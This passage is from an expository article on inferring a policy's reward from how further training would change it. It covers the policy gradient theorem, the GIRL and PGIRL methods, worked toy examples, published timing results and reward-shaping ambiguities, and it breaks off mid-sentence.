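# Inferring a Policy's Reward from How Further Training Changes It

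## What does it mean to infer a reward from further training?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to make better decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with recorded decisions and looks for an unknown reward that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system optimises.

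Pirotta and Restelli (2016) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* that inferring the reward is useful even when the behaviour itself can be copied, because a copy is good only for the recorded situations. If the environment changes, the best behaviour may change too, and someone who knows the reward can work out the new behaviour. A humanoid robot that watches a person may also be physically unable to perform the person's movements, but it could still pursue the same goal.

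Most IRL methods find the reward by training one policy (a rule for choosing actions) after another, each on a different guess. A possible shortcut relies on the fact that a policy already optimal for some reward can't be improved by small steps of further training on that reward. The investigator can therefore check how further training on a guessed reward would change the existing policy, and count a large change as evidence against the guess.

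### Policies, returns and gradients

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action in each state. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem is an MDP without the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as such a problem, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is unspecified.

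A policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The parameters $\theta$ are its adjustable part, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the policies that one can reach by varying $\theta$ make up the policy's class. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the policy earns:

$$J(\theta,R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

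With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal for $R$ within its class if no other setting of $\theta$ gives a higher return.

In a toy example, a cart starts at a random distance $s$ from a mark. The policy makes one correction, moving the cart back by $a=\theta s$, and the episode ends. The reward penalises both the remaining distance and the effort of moving: $R(s,a)=-\omega(s-a)^2-(1-\omega)a^2$, where $\omega$ sets how much the remaining distance matters. The reward is highest when $\theta=\omega$, so if effort and distance matter equally, the cart should go halfway.

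For anything less trivial, training has to find the best $\theta$, and one common way is to follow the policy gradient: the derivative of the return with respect to the policy's parameters. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it has a convenient form, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,R)=\sum_{s}d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

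The factor $d^{\pi}(s)$ is a discounted count of how often the policy visits state $s$, so states the policy never reaches contribute nothing to the gradient. The factor $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is how the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ changes with the parameters. The factor $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on. The gradient therefore points towards parameters that make well-rewarded actions more likely, mostly in the states the policy visits most.

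The formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$, as Sutton and his co-authors stress. Changing the policy changes which states it visits, but one can compute the gradient without knowing how those visits change, and so can estimate it from trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) of the current policy alone. The reward enters the formula only through $Q^{\pi}$. The other two factors depend on the policy and the environment, so an investigator can score the same batch of trajectories under different rewards and get a gradient for each.

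Policy gradient training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves $\theta$ a small distance along it, so $\theta$ stops changing where the gradient is zero. Sutton and colleagues also showed that a version of this process drives the gradient to zero if rewards are bounded, the steps shrink suitably, and $Q^{\pi}$ is suitably approximated.

### Guess, solve, compare, repeat

IRL methods usually rely heavily on training. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many methods fit one template. The investigator starts with a hypothesised reward, solves the MDP for it, compares the resulting behaviour with the observed behaviour, adjusts the reward to reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process until the two behaviours agree. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents most IRL algorithms as an iteration of two coupled steps.

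This is easy for the cart. Suppose the observed policy corrects three quarters of the distance ($\theta=0.75$) and the investigator doesn't know $\omega$. The investigator guesses $\omega=0.5$, trains a policy on that reward, and sees it settle at $\theta=0.5$. Since this is below 0.75, the investigator raises the guess and trains again, reaching $\omega=0.75$ after a few rounds.

The difficulty lies in the training step. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) call this step the inner loop and the adjustment of the reward the outer loop. They point out that this arrangement turns the relatively easy problem of imitating someone into repeatedly solving the hard problem of reinforcement learning. The inner loop is hard because it requires exploration. A learner that starts from nothing has to discover which sequences of actions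 lead to reward, and if only one long sequence does, there may be no partial success to guide the search. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems a standard IRL algorithm needs on the order of $|A|^{T}$ interactions, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps in an episode, just to come within half the maximum value of the demonstrated performance. With four actions and twenty steps, that is about a trillion interactions.

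This is a worst case, and real problems usually offer more guidance, but running the loop can still take hours. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, timed eight existing methods on simulated control tasks. Depending on the method, a run took 1.4 to 9.8 hours on a small maze and 3.3 to 18.4 hours on a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm. Their own method, which has no loop between reward and policy, took 0.4 and 1.9 hours respectively, including the time to train the model of the demonstrated behaviour that it relies on. These figures are only a rough guide to how much time the loop adds, because the methods also differ in other ways and all had the same budget of steps.

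Some methods shorten the inner step without removing it. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the nested structure with a single loop, which improves the policy only a little before each adjustment of the reward. However, the online version of this method was the slowest on all six tasks in the timings by Chen and colleagues. If every method ran for the same number of steps, those timings would not show any advantage it has in needing fewer. Swamy and colleagues instead start the learner from states in the demonstrations. The demonstrations already show where good behaviour leads, so the learner doesn't have to find out for itself, and the number of interactions per round falls from exponential to polynomial in the length of the episode. The learner still has to learn something for each new reward.

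Even after all this work, the inferred reward may not be the right one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its iterative algorithm produces a policy that performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, but notes that the algorithm may never recover that reward. This guarantee is enough for someone who wants a good imitation, but not for someone who wants to know what a policy optimises.

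### Testing a reward at the policy itself

The alternative begins with a fact from elementary calculus. Suppose that $\theta$ maximises the return under $R$ within the policy's class, that the maximum does not lie on the edge of the allowed range, and that the return is differentiable there. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,R)=0.$$

If the gradient were a non-zero vector $g$, a small step $\alpha g$ would raise the return by roughly $\alpha\|g\|^2$, so $\theta$ would not maximize the return. Pirotta and Restelli build their method on this observation, and *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) presents a zero gradient as a necessary condition for optimality.

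A zero gradient is necessary for a policy to be optimal for $R$ within its class, so an exact gradient that differs from zero rules out optimality. A zero gradient is consistent with optimality but doesn't establish it, because the gradient is also zero at a minimum, and a reward of zero everywhere gives a zero gradient for every policy.

In the cart example, the derivative of the return is $2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2](\omega-\theta)$, and the observed policy has $\theta=0.75$. Under the candidate $\omega=0.5$ the derivative is $-0.5\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, so further training would make the corrections smaller. Under $\omega=0.9$ it is $+0.3\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, so training would make them larger. Under $\omega=0.75$ it is zero. The investigator reaches the same answer as before without training any policies. This could save far more work in a maze, where the observed policy already follows a route through.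 Instead of finding a route again for each candidate, the investigator only has to compute whether a small change to the policy would increase the return.

The test is local because it compares the policy only with its near neighbours. A policy that is the best in its neighbourhood for $R$ passes even if a quite different policy would earn far more. The test is also relative to a class of policies. The cart's policy has one parameter, and "optimal" here means that no other fraction does better. A more flexible policy might do better still, for instance by correcting large distances more strongly than small ones, if the reward favoured this.

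There are two ways to put this into practice. One is to solve the zero-gradient condition for the reward. In the cart's case the equation is $\omega-0.75=0$. In general, one searches a family of rewards for the one that makes the gradient as small as possible, as Pirotta and Restelli's gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL) algorithm does. The other way, the fine-tuning probe, is to run the training. The investigator fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy on each candidate reward for a while and measures how far its behaviour moves. This requires some training for each candidate, but the training starts from a finished policy rather than from nothing. Because the probe takes many training steps, it can also reveal things that a derivative at a single point cannot.

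Solving for the reward has a published literature, with theorems and experiments. The fine-tuning probe follows from the same calculus, but there seems to be no published study devoted to it, so most of the claims one can make for it are derived mathematically rather than tested.

What does an investigator need? First of all the policy, with its parameters, in a form that one can differentiate. If only a record of behaviour exists, one has to fit a policy to it by choosing the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is behavioural cloning, and any error in the fit carries over into the gradient. The formula above also assumes that the policy chooses with some randomness. Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding a little zero-mean Gaussian noise to the actions of a deterministic policy where the actions are continuous. (For the cart, noise of a fixed size leaves the derivative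 exactly as it was.)

The investigator also needs trajectories of that policy in its environment to estimate the gradient. For GIRL, a fixed set of recordings is enough, without a model of the environment's dynamics. The fine-tuning probe will normally need the environment itself, or a simulator, because the policy changes as it trains and the old recordings no longer show what it would do.

Both forms of the test also need a set of candidate rewards. This can be a short list, or a family such as $R(s,a)=\omega^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of fixed reward features (progress, energy used, collisions) and $\omega$ now stands for a vector of weights to be found. Neither form can find a reward outside the set. If the policy optimises a reward that nobody included, the investigator will at best see every candidate fail.

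### Other methods that use gradients

The word "gradient" appears in the names of IRL methods that work quite differently. The one most likely to cause confusion is from Neu and Szepesvári (2007), *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. They differentiate with respect to the reward's parameters, which they write as $\theta$, to reduce the mismatch between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those of the policy that is near-optimal for the current reward. Computing that mismatch requires the near-optimal policy, so every adjustment of the reward involves solving an MDP. This makes it a guess-and-solve method that chooses the next guess more carefully. In their experiments on a grid of 100 squares they allowed 100 adjustments, and in their conclusions they call the need to solve MDPs many times a significant barrier to using the method.

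The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues also uses a gradient, taken with respect to the action. At each state, it measures how the demonstrator's action probabilities change between neighbouring actions and reconstructs the values that would produce those changes. This method assumes that the demonstrator follows a particular random rule that makes better actions exponentially more likely, whereas the zero-gradient test assumes only that the policy is optimal within its class.

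Finally, a record of a policy's successive updates during learning is a different and richer kind of data, because each update shows a direction of improvement under the unknown reward. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer the reward from such a record in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*.

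## How does gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning find a reward?

### Earlier work in control engineering

Control engineers inferred objectives from optimality conditions before anyone used policy gradients to do so, and they call the problem inverse optimal control. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) starts with recorded decisions that are optimal, or nearly so, for an unknown objective. Optimal decisions satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-derivative rule to problems with constraints, so the method picks the objective under which the recorded decisions come closest to satisfying them. In the paper's control example, the method needs the matrices that determine how the system moves.

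The method in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) favours rewards that have a small gradient and a steep peak at the demonstrated path. It requires a function that gives the exact next state for any state and action, along with that function's derivatives. The method in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) requires the equation of motion and its derivatives. On a linear control problem, it took 4 seconds, while three methods that repeatedly solve the control problem took 68 to 280 seconds. *Inverse KKT* (Englert and Toussaint, 2015) handles motions with contact, such as a robot opening a door. It requires formulas for the features and contacts that can be differentiated with respect to the robot's positions.

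All four differentiate the objective with respect to the decisions or the path. This requires a model, because calculating how the objective would change if the robot had moved slightly differently depends on knowing what that movement would lead to.

### Minimising the gradient

GIRL instead differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters, so by the policy gradient theorem it doesn't need a model of the dynamics. Pirotta and Restelli say that the related methods of Levine and Koltun and of Johnson and colleagues differ from GIRL in requiring known dynamics.

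For a family of rewards $R_\omega(s,a)$ with adjustable weights $\omega$, GIRL's choice is

$$\hat\omega=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{y}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,R_\omega)\big\|_x^{\,y}.$$

Here $x \ge 1$ selects the norm, which measures a vector's length, and $y \ge 1$ is the power to which that length is raised. Pirotta and Restelli set both to 2, which gives half the squared Euclidean length. GIRL holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the reward, whereas policy gradient training does the reverse.

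A small example shows all the steps. A policy makes a single decision, a number $a$, which it draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 0.5. There are two reward features,

$$\phi_1(a)=-a^2,\qquad \phi_2(a)=-(a-1)^2,$$

so $\phi_1$ rewards actions close to 0 and $\phi_2$ rewards actions close to 1. The candidate rewards are the mixtures $\omega_1\phi_1+\omega_2\phi_2$. The investigator observes a policy with $\theta=0.3$ and wants to know which mixture it optimises.

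Since $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=\theta^2+0.25$, the expected value of each feature is

$$J_1(\theta)=-\theta^2-0.25,\qquad J_2(\theta)=-(\theta-1)^2-0.25,$$

and the derivatives are $-2\theta$ and $2(1-\theta)$. At $\theta=0.3$ they equal $-0.6$ and $1.4$. Training on $\phi_1$ alone would lower the mean, and training on $\phi_2$ alone would raise it more than twice as fast. The two pulls cancel when

$$-0.6\,\omega_1+1.4\,\omega_2=0.$$

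If the weights must also sum to 1, the only solution is $\omega=(0.7,\,0.3)$. With these weights, the reward is $-0.7a^2-0.3(a-1)^2=-(a-0.3)^2-0.21$, which confirms the solution because its expected value is highest at $\theta=0.3$.

In a real problem there is no formula for $J_1$ and $J_2$, and the investigator estimates the gradients from data. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, averages over $N$ trajectories:

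$$\hat g_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^n_t|s^n_t)\Big]\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(s^n_t,a^n_t)\Big].$$

The factor on the left is the direction in parameter space that would make the recorded actions more likely. The factor on the right is how much of feature $i$ the trajectory collected. In the example, the left factor is $(a-\theta)/0.25$. Suppose the recorded actions are 0.8 and $-0.2$. For $a=0.8$, the left factor is 2 and the features are $-0.64$ and $-0.04$, so the products are $-1.28$ and $-0.08$. For $a=-0.2$, the left factor is $-2$ and the features are $-0.04$ and $-1.44$, so the products are $0.08$ and $2.88$. The averages are $-0.6$ and $1.4$, which equal the exact gradients because the two actions were chosen to be exactly one standard deviation either side of the mean. A random pair would usually give different averages.

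### Rewards that are linear in the weights

The mixture in the example belongs to the family $R_\omega=\omega^\top\phi$, where the return is a weighted sum of the returns for the individual features. The gradient is then a weighted sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,R_\omega)=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)=D\,\omega.$$

The Jacobian $D$ is the matrix whose $q$ columns are the policy gradients for the individual features, with one row for each of the $d$ policy parameters. In the example, $D$ is the single row $(-0.6,\ 1.4)$. Once the investigator has estimated $D$, they can find the gradient for any reward in the family with one multiplication.

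The search over $\omega$ is also easy in this case, because the squared length of $D\omega$ is a convex function of $\omega$. Its graph is a bowl, possibly with a flat floor, so any method that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom.

Pirotta and Restelli's lemma is too broad as stated. They claim that the objective is convex whenever the reward model is convex in $\omega$, which would include many non-linear models. The running example provides a counterexample. The reward $-a^2+\omega^2(a+1)^2$ is convex in $\omega$ for every action. At $\theta=0.3$ its policy gradient is $-0.6+2.6\,\omega^2$, which is zero at $\omega\approx\pm0.48$ but $-0.6$ at $\omega=0$. The objective therefore has a hump between two minima, which a convex function can't have. A search that starts at $\omega=0$ would stay there, because the objective's slope is zero at the top of the hump, and would return a reward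 that the policy doesn't optimise.

The lemma fails because a policy gradient adds some rewards and subtracts others. If one action becomes more likely, others must become less likely, so their rewards are subtracted, and subtracting a convex function can destroy convexity. The guarantee still holds for rewards that are linear in the weights, with or without a fixed extra term. GIRL can also be used with other reward models, but a downhill search may not reach the best answer.

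### Why the weights lie on a simplex

Minimising the length of $D\omega$ has a useless solution, $\omega=0$, and shrinking the weights towards zero can also reduce the length. In the example, $(0.5,\,0.5)$ leaves a gradient of 0.4 and $(0.6,\,0.4)$ leaves 0.2, so the second mixture explains the policy better. But $(0.05,\,0.05)$, the first mixture at a tenth of the scale, leaves only 0.04. Scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the comparison is meaningful only between weights of the same overall size.

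Pirotta and Restelli therefore require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The set of such weights is called the simplex. With two features it is the line segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and with three it is a triangle. In the example, the gradient for weights on this segment is $1.4-2\omega_1$, which is zero only at $\omega_1=0.7$.

The methods from control engineering have the same problem and fix it in similar ways. Keshavarz and colleagues set the weight of one known part of the objective to 1. Johnson and colleagues suggest doing the same where possible, and Englert and Toussaint require the weights to be non-negative and sum to at least 1.

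Pirotta and Restelli write that the restriction to the simplex loses no generality. That is true of the sum, since one can always rescale a set of non-negative weights, but the ban on negative weights does exclude some rewards. Consider a policy with $\theta=1.2$ in the running example. It is optimal for the weights $(-0.2,\,1.2)$, a reward for staying near 1 while also getting away from 0. Those weights are outside the simplex, and no weights inside it bring the gradient to zero, because both features now pull the mean downwards. Anyone who uses the method has to decide beforehand which sign each feature should have. (Including each feature twice, once with a minus sign, doesn't help. Equal weights on the two copies make a reward of zero everywhere, so the useless answer is back inside the simplex.)

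### PGIRL

For linear rewards there is a way to find the weights without a search, which Pirotta and Restelli call PGIRL, for plane GIRL. It uses the Gram matrix

$$G=D^\top D,$$

a square table with $q$ rows and columns, whose entries are the inner products of the feature gradients with one another. Since $\omega^\top G\,\omega=\|D\omega\|^2$, the weights that make the gradient zero are exactly those in the null space of $G$, the set of vectors that $G$ sends to zero. In the example,

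$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.84\\-0.84&1.96\end{pmatrix},\qquad G\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The null space is the line through $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and dividing by the sum of the entries picks out the point on the simplex.

Given the gradients, the computation takes on the order of $q^2d+q^3$ operations. Filling in the table takes about $q^2$ inner products of vectors of length $d$, and finding the null space of a $q\times q$ matrix takes about $q^3$ operations. The total grows only linearly with the number of policy parameters, $d$. With ten features and a million policy parameters, the first term is a hundred million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. This total excludes estimating the ten gradients from trajectories, which will usually take more computation.

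The null space may contain more than one direction, and it always does when there are at least two more features than policy parameters. Many rewards then satisfy the zero-gradient condition, so the investigator needs another criterion to choose among them.

The null space may also contain only the zero vector, which is the normal case with noisy estimates, provided that there are no more features than parameters. Pirotta and Restelli then use the plane in the method's name. They treat the columns of $G$ as $q$ points, lay a plane through them, and take the weights from the direction perpendicular to it. A vector $\omega$ is perpendicular to that plane when all the entries of $G\omega$ are equal. The same condition minimizes $\omega^\top G\,\omega$ among weights with a fixed sum, so the plane gives the same weights as GIRL's search, as long as none of them is negative. If the policy is exactly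 stationary for some mixture, the equal entries are all zero and the weights lie in the null space as before.

### The weights as exchange rates

Pirotta and Restelli also interpret the method in terms of multi-objective optimization. This interpretation replaces the single unknown reward with $q$ separate goals, where $J_i(\theta)$ is the policy's score on the $i$-th. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A policy is Pareto-stationary if some non-negative weights that sum to 1 make the weighted sum of the gradients of the $J_i$ zero, which is also GIRL's condition for a perfect fit. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but the converse does not hold.

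In the running example, the goals are to be near 0 and to be near 1. A mean of $\theta=1.2$ is a bad compromise because both gradients, $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, are negative, so reducing $\theta$ helps with both goals. Pirotta and Restelli call the set of directions that improve every goal the ascent cone. For any mean between 0 and 1, the gradients have opposite signs, so every change that helps with one goal hurts the other and the ascent cone is empty. The weighted gradients cancel when $\omega=(1-\theta,\ \theta)$. Every policy in that range is therefore a sensible compromise under some weighting of the goals, and its mean determines that weighting.

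The relative size of the weights comes from how much one goal gains when the other loses. At $\theta=0.3$, a small increase in the mean gains 1.4 units on the second goal for every 0.6 units lost on the first. Someone who valued the goals equally would keep increasing the mean until $\theta$ reached 0.5. If 0.3 is optimal, the gain and the loss must cancel under the policy's reward, so a unit of the first goal must count for $1.4/0.6\approx2.3$ units of the second, which is the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. Economists reason similarly when they infer how much a shopper values two goods from the prices at which the shopper stops exchanging one for the other.

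If we plot every policy as a point with coordinates $(J_1,J_2)$, the Pareto-optimal ones form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The policy with $\theta=0.3$ is at $(-0.34,\,-0.74)$. The tangent to the curve there has direction $(-0.6,\,1.4)$, which is perpendicular to the weights $(0.7,\,0.3)$. PGIRL finds this tangent (a plane when there are more than two goals) from the gradients at that single point, without tracing the rest of the curve. Pirotta and Restelli tried this on a control problem with two goals. The line PGIRL found became more accurate with more data, and with 1,000 recorded trajectories it was almost tangent to the true frontier.

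### How fast it is

The control problem was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard test in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action and the costs are quadratic. For the main comparison, Pirotta and Restelli drew 20 sets of true weights at random from the simplex for each problem size and generated five datasets. They estimated the gradient with REINFORCE and its refinement GPOMDP, each with and without a correction that reduces noise, and with the natural-gradient method eNAC. For the five-dimensional problem, they report the following average computing times, with each range running from the fastest of the five estimators to the slowest.

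| Recorded episodes | PGIRL (seconds) | GIRL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 3.2 to 46 |
| 100 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 32 to 250 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 to 1.68 | 257 to 3,613 |

At 1,000 episodes, PGIRL took about 1.7 seconds with any estimator, while GIRL took between four minutes and an hour. This gap is somewhat misleading. PGIRL only estimates one gradient per feature, whereas GIRL ran a general-purpose optimiser for up to 500 evaluations of its objective, and the times suggest that it went back to the trajectories at each evaluation. For linear rewards, it could instead estimate the Jacobian $D$ once and search over $\|D\omega\|^2$ with almost no further computation. The table therefore mostly shows the time saved by storing $D$. GIRL's advantage is that it also accepts non-linear rewards, which have no fixed $D$ to store.

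Neither column includes a method that retrains a policy for every guess, so the table doesn't show how much time the zero-gradient condition saves over the usual loop. Johnson and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Besides the linear problem, they timed a unicycle model, where their method took 2 seconds and the three that solve the forward problem repeatedly took 63 to 448, and the calibration of an elastic rod, where their method took 1 second and the others took 9 to 95. However, their method used known equations of motion, which GIRL doesn't need.

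### The mountain car

Pirotta and Restelli compared PGIRL with four other methods on the classic mountain car problem, in which a car in a valley has to reach a goal on the hillside. They used the set-up from an earlier comparison by Klein and colleagues, except that the demonstrator chose a random action one time in ten. The other methods were CSI and SCIRL, which turn IRL into a classification problem; REPS, which also uses randomly generated behaviour; and a classifier that copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward.

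The researchers didn't give PGIRL the demonstrator's policy, so they first had to estimate it by behavioural cloning. The policy they fitted scores each action with a linear function of the car's state and is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. The reward was a weighted sum of 49 radial features, smooth bumps on a 7 by 7 grid over the possible states. After PGIRL found the weights, the researchers trained a new policy on the resulting reward and counted how many steps it needed to reach the goal from a random position in the valley.

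PGIRL did better than all the other methods with very few samples, but ranked in the middle with more. To find out why, Pirotta and Restelli examined the recovered rewards and saw that they favoured lower speeds near the goal, which made the car slightly slower than with CSI and SCIRL. They also point out that CSI and SCIRL use heuristics to generate additional samples, so those methods had more data than PGIRL.

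The result supports PGIRL as a way to get decent behaviour from a short recording. It is weaker evidence that PGIRL finds the right reward, because steps to the goal measure the retrained policy's behaviour, and a policy trained on a wrong reward can also get the car up the hill. The reward also has 49 weights, while the fitted policy, with the usual three actions, has nine parameters, three for each action. Setting the gradient to zero therefore gives nine equations for 49 unknowns, so many rewards must have had zero gradient, and PGIRL's answer depended on the rule for choosing among them. In their experiments, Pirotta and Restelli preferred solutions with few non-zero weights.

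### Later uses

Huang, Braghin and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used GIRL to teach a simulated car to drive along a straight road, keep to a speed limit and halt at a stop sign. A person drove 150 trajectories with pedals and a steering wheel, 30 of them badly on purpose. The reward features were all penalties, and Huang and colleagues reasoned that flawless driving would leave them at zero, so the car would never learn about the penalties.

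They fitted a policy to the recordings, with an action that was linear in nine hand-built features of the situation, and checked in the simulator that it at least braked near the stop sign. They then used GIRL to infer the reward weights, which were 0.55 for stopping at the right place, 0.16 for staying under the speed limit, and 0.29 for avoiding harsh acceleration or braking.

The last step was ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, using DDPG and REINFORCE. DDPG, which trains neural networks, started from random parameters. REINFORCE started from the policy that Huang and colleagues had fitted to the human driver, so this run was also an unintended fine-tuning probe of the reward GIRL had found. If that reward had zero gradient at the fitted policy, REINFORCE would have left the policy unchanged, at least under the conditions of the recordings. But they describe the return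 as levelling off while the gradient approached zero, so the gradient can't have been zero at the start, and training did change the policy. They also report that the trained car drove better than the human in some respects.

There are several possible reasons for the improvement. A fifth of the recordings were deliberately bad, so a policy fitted to them is unlikely to be optimal for any sensible reward. When the demonstrator isn't optimal, three reward weights are also unlikely to make the gradient exactly zero across nine or more policy parameters. And the training always began at 60 km/h, which may not match the conditions in which the person drove. Whatever the reason, the improvement suggests that these weights at best approximate what the driver was optimising.

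*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* uses the size of the gradient to choose which features the reward should have. A set of features can always bring the gradient at least as close to zero as any of its subsets can, so choosing by gradient size alone would favour the largest set. The method solves GIRL's problem for each set, with the weights on the same simplex, and adds a penalty that grows with the richness of the set and shrinks with the number of recorded trajectories. It then selects the set with the lowest total. The experiments are again simulations of a linear-quadratic regulator.

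There seems to be no new version of GIRL from 2025 or 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) describes an algorithm also called GIRL, short for gradient inverse reinforcement learning, but it is a different method that computes a new optimal policy for every reward it tries.

*Data-driven inverse optimal control for continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Asl, Le and Uchibe, 2026) presents one algorithm that needs no model of the dynamics and another that needs only part of one, so the control-engineering methods are losing the need for a full model, which once set them apart from GIRL.

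*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) returns to a formulation by Ng and Russell. It looks for a reward that satisfies a set of inequalities requiring the policy's action in every state to be at least as good as each alternative. On a grid of 256 squares this took 1.65 seconds, and the optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the original in 94% of the squares. Unlike a zero gradient, the inequalities guarantee that the policy is optimal among all policies, but the investigator has to know the probability of every transition under every action, including actions the policy never takes.

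## Which rewards leave a policy unmoved, and how is one chosen?

GIRL returns a reward that makes the policy gradient zero, or as small as the candidate rewards allow, but other rewards usually do the same. Some of these lead to exactly the same behaviour as the reward that the policy optimises, so confusing them often does no harm. Others make every policy equally good, or make the observed policy the worst one available.

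### Rewards that training can't tell apart

A constant reward, including zero, leaves every policy unmoved. If the reward is 5 at every step, every policy has a discounted return of $5/(1-\gamma)$. Adding a constant to any other reward therefore shifts all returns equally and leaves the gradient unchanged. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also keeps a zero gradient at zero.

When the policy can end the episode, adding a constant to each step's reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the car now does best by never arriving.

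Potential shaping produces a larger family of equivalent rewards. It takes any function $\chi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds its discounted change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(s')\,|\,s,a]-\chi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms are $\gamma\chi(s_1)-\chi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\chi(s_2)-\gamma\chi(s_1)$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, which leaves only $-\chi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the return changes by the same amount for every policy. The returns under $R$ and $R'$ therefore have the same gradient at every $\theta$, and neither GIRL nor a fine-tuning probe that follows exact gradients can distinguish the two rewards.

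For example, suppose a robot in a corridor earns 1 point for reaching a charger, and the potential is higher the closer the robot is to the charger. With shaping, the robot also earns a bonus for each metre it moves toward the charger and loses the same amount for each metre it moves away. The original reward suggests that the robot's goal is to get electricity, and the shaped reward suggests that its goal is to move forward, but both rewards have the same optimal policies.

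The difference matters if the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 result by Ng and co-authors that shaping is safe in every environment if the reward depends on the state the system reaches next. $R'(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and the action, so it has the old transition probabilities built in. If someone rewires the robot so that the command "forward" moves it backwards, $R'$ still rewards the command, while $R$ still rewards reaching the charger.

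An investigator can also accidentally choose features that let GIRL return a reward that explains nothing about the policy. If one feature is constant or only a shaping term, giving it all the weight makes the gradient exactly zero and still satisfies the simplex constraint.

### Minima and saddles

In the running example, where $\theta=0.3$ and the candidate rewards mix $-a^2$ and $-(a-1)^2$, the weights $(-0.7,\,-0.3)$ give a zero gradient just as $(0.7,\,0.3)$ do, because negating a zero gradient leaves it zero. With the negative weights, the reward is $(a-0.3)^2+0.21$, which is lowest at $a=0.3$. The policy therefore passes the zero-gradient test even though every other mean would give a higher expected reward.

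The second derivative of the return, $-2(\omega_1+\omega_2)$, distinguishes the two cases. It is $-2$ for the positive weights, which indicates a maximum, and $+2$ for the negative weights, which indicates a minimum. The simplex constraint excludes the negative weights here, but it does not exclude minima in general. If the investigator had defined the features as $a^2$ and $(a-1)^2$, which reward keeping away from 0 and from 1, the weights $(0.7,\,0.3)$ would be on the simplex and the policy would have the lowest possible return.

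A policy with several parameters can also be at a saddle, where its return is highest along some directions and lowest along others. For example, if a policy chooses two numbers with means of zero, and the reward is $-a_1^2+a_2^2$, the gradient with respect to those means is zero. Moving the first mean lowers the return, while moving the second raises it.

### When does a zero gradient prove optimality?

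For some classes of policy, every stationary point is a global optimum. The simplest case is a table with a separate adjustable probability for each action in each state. For such policies, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that

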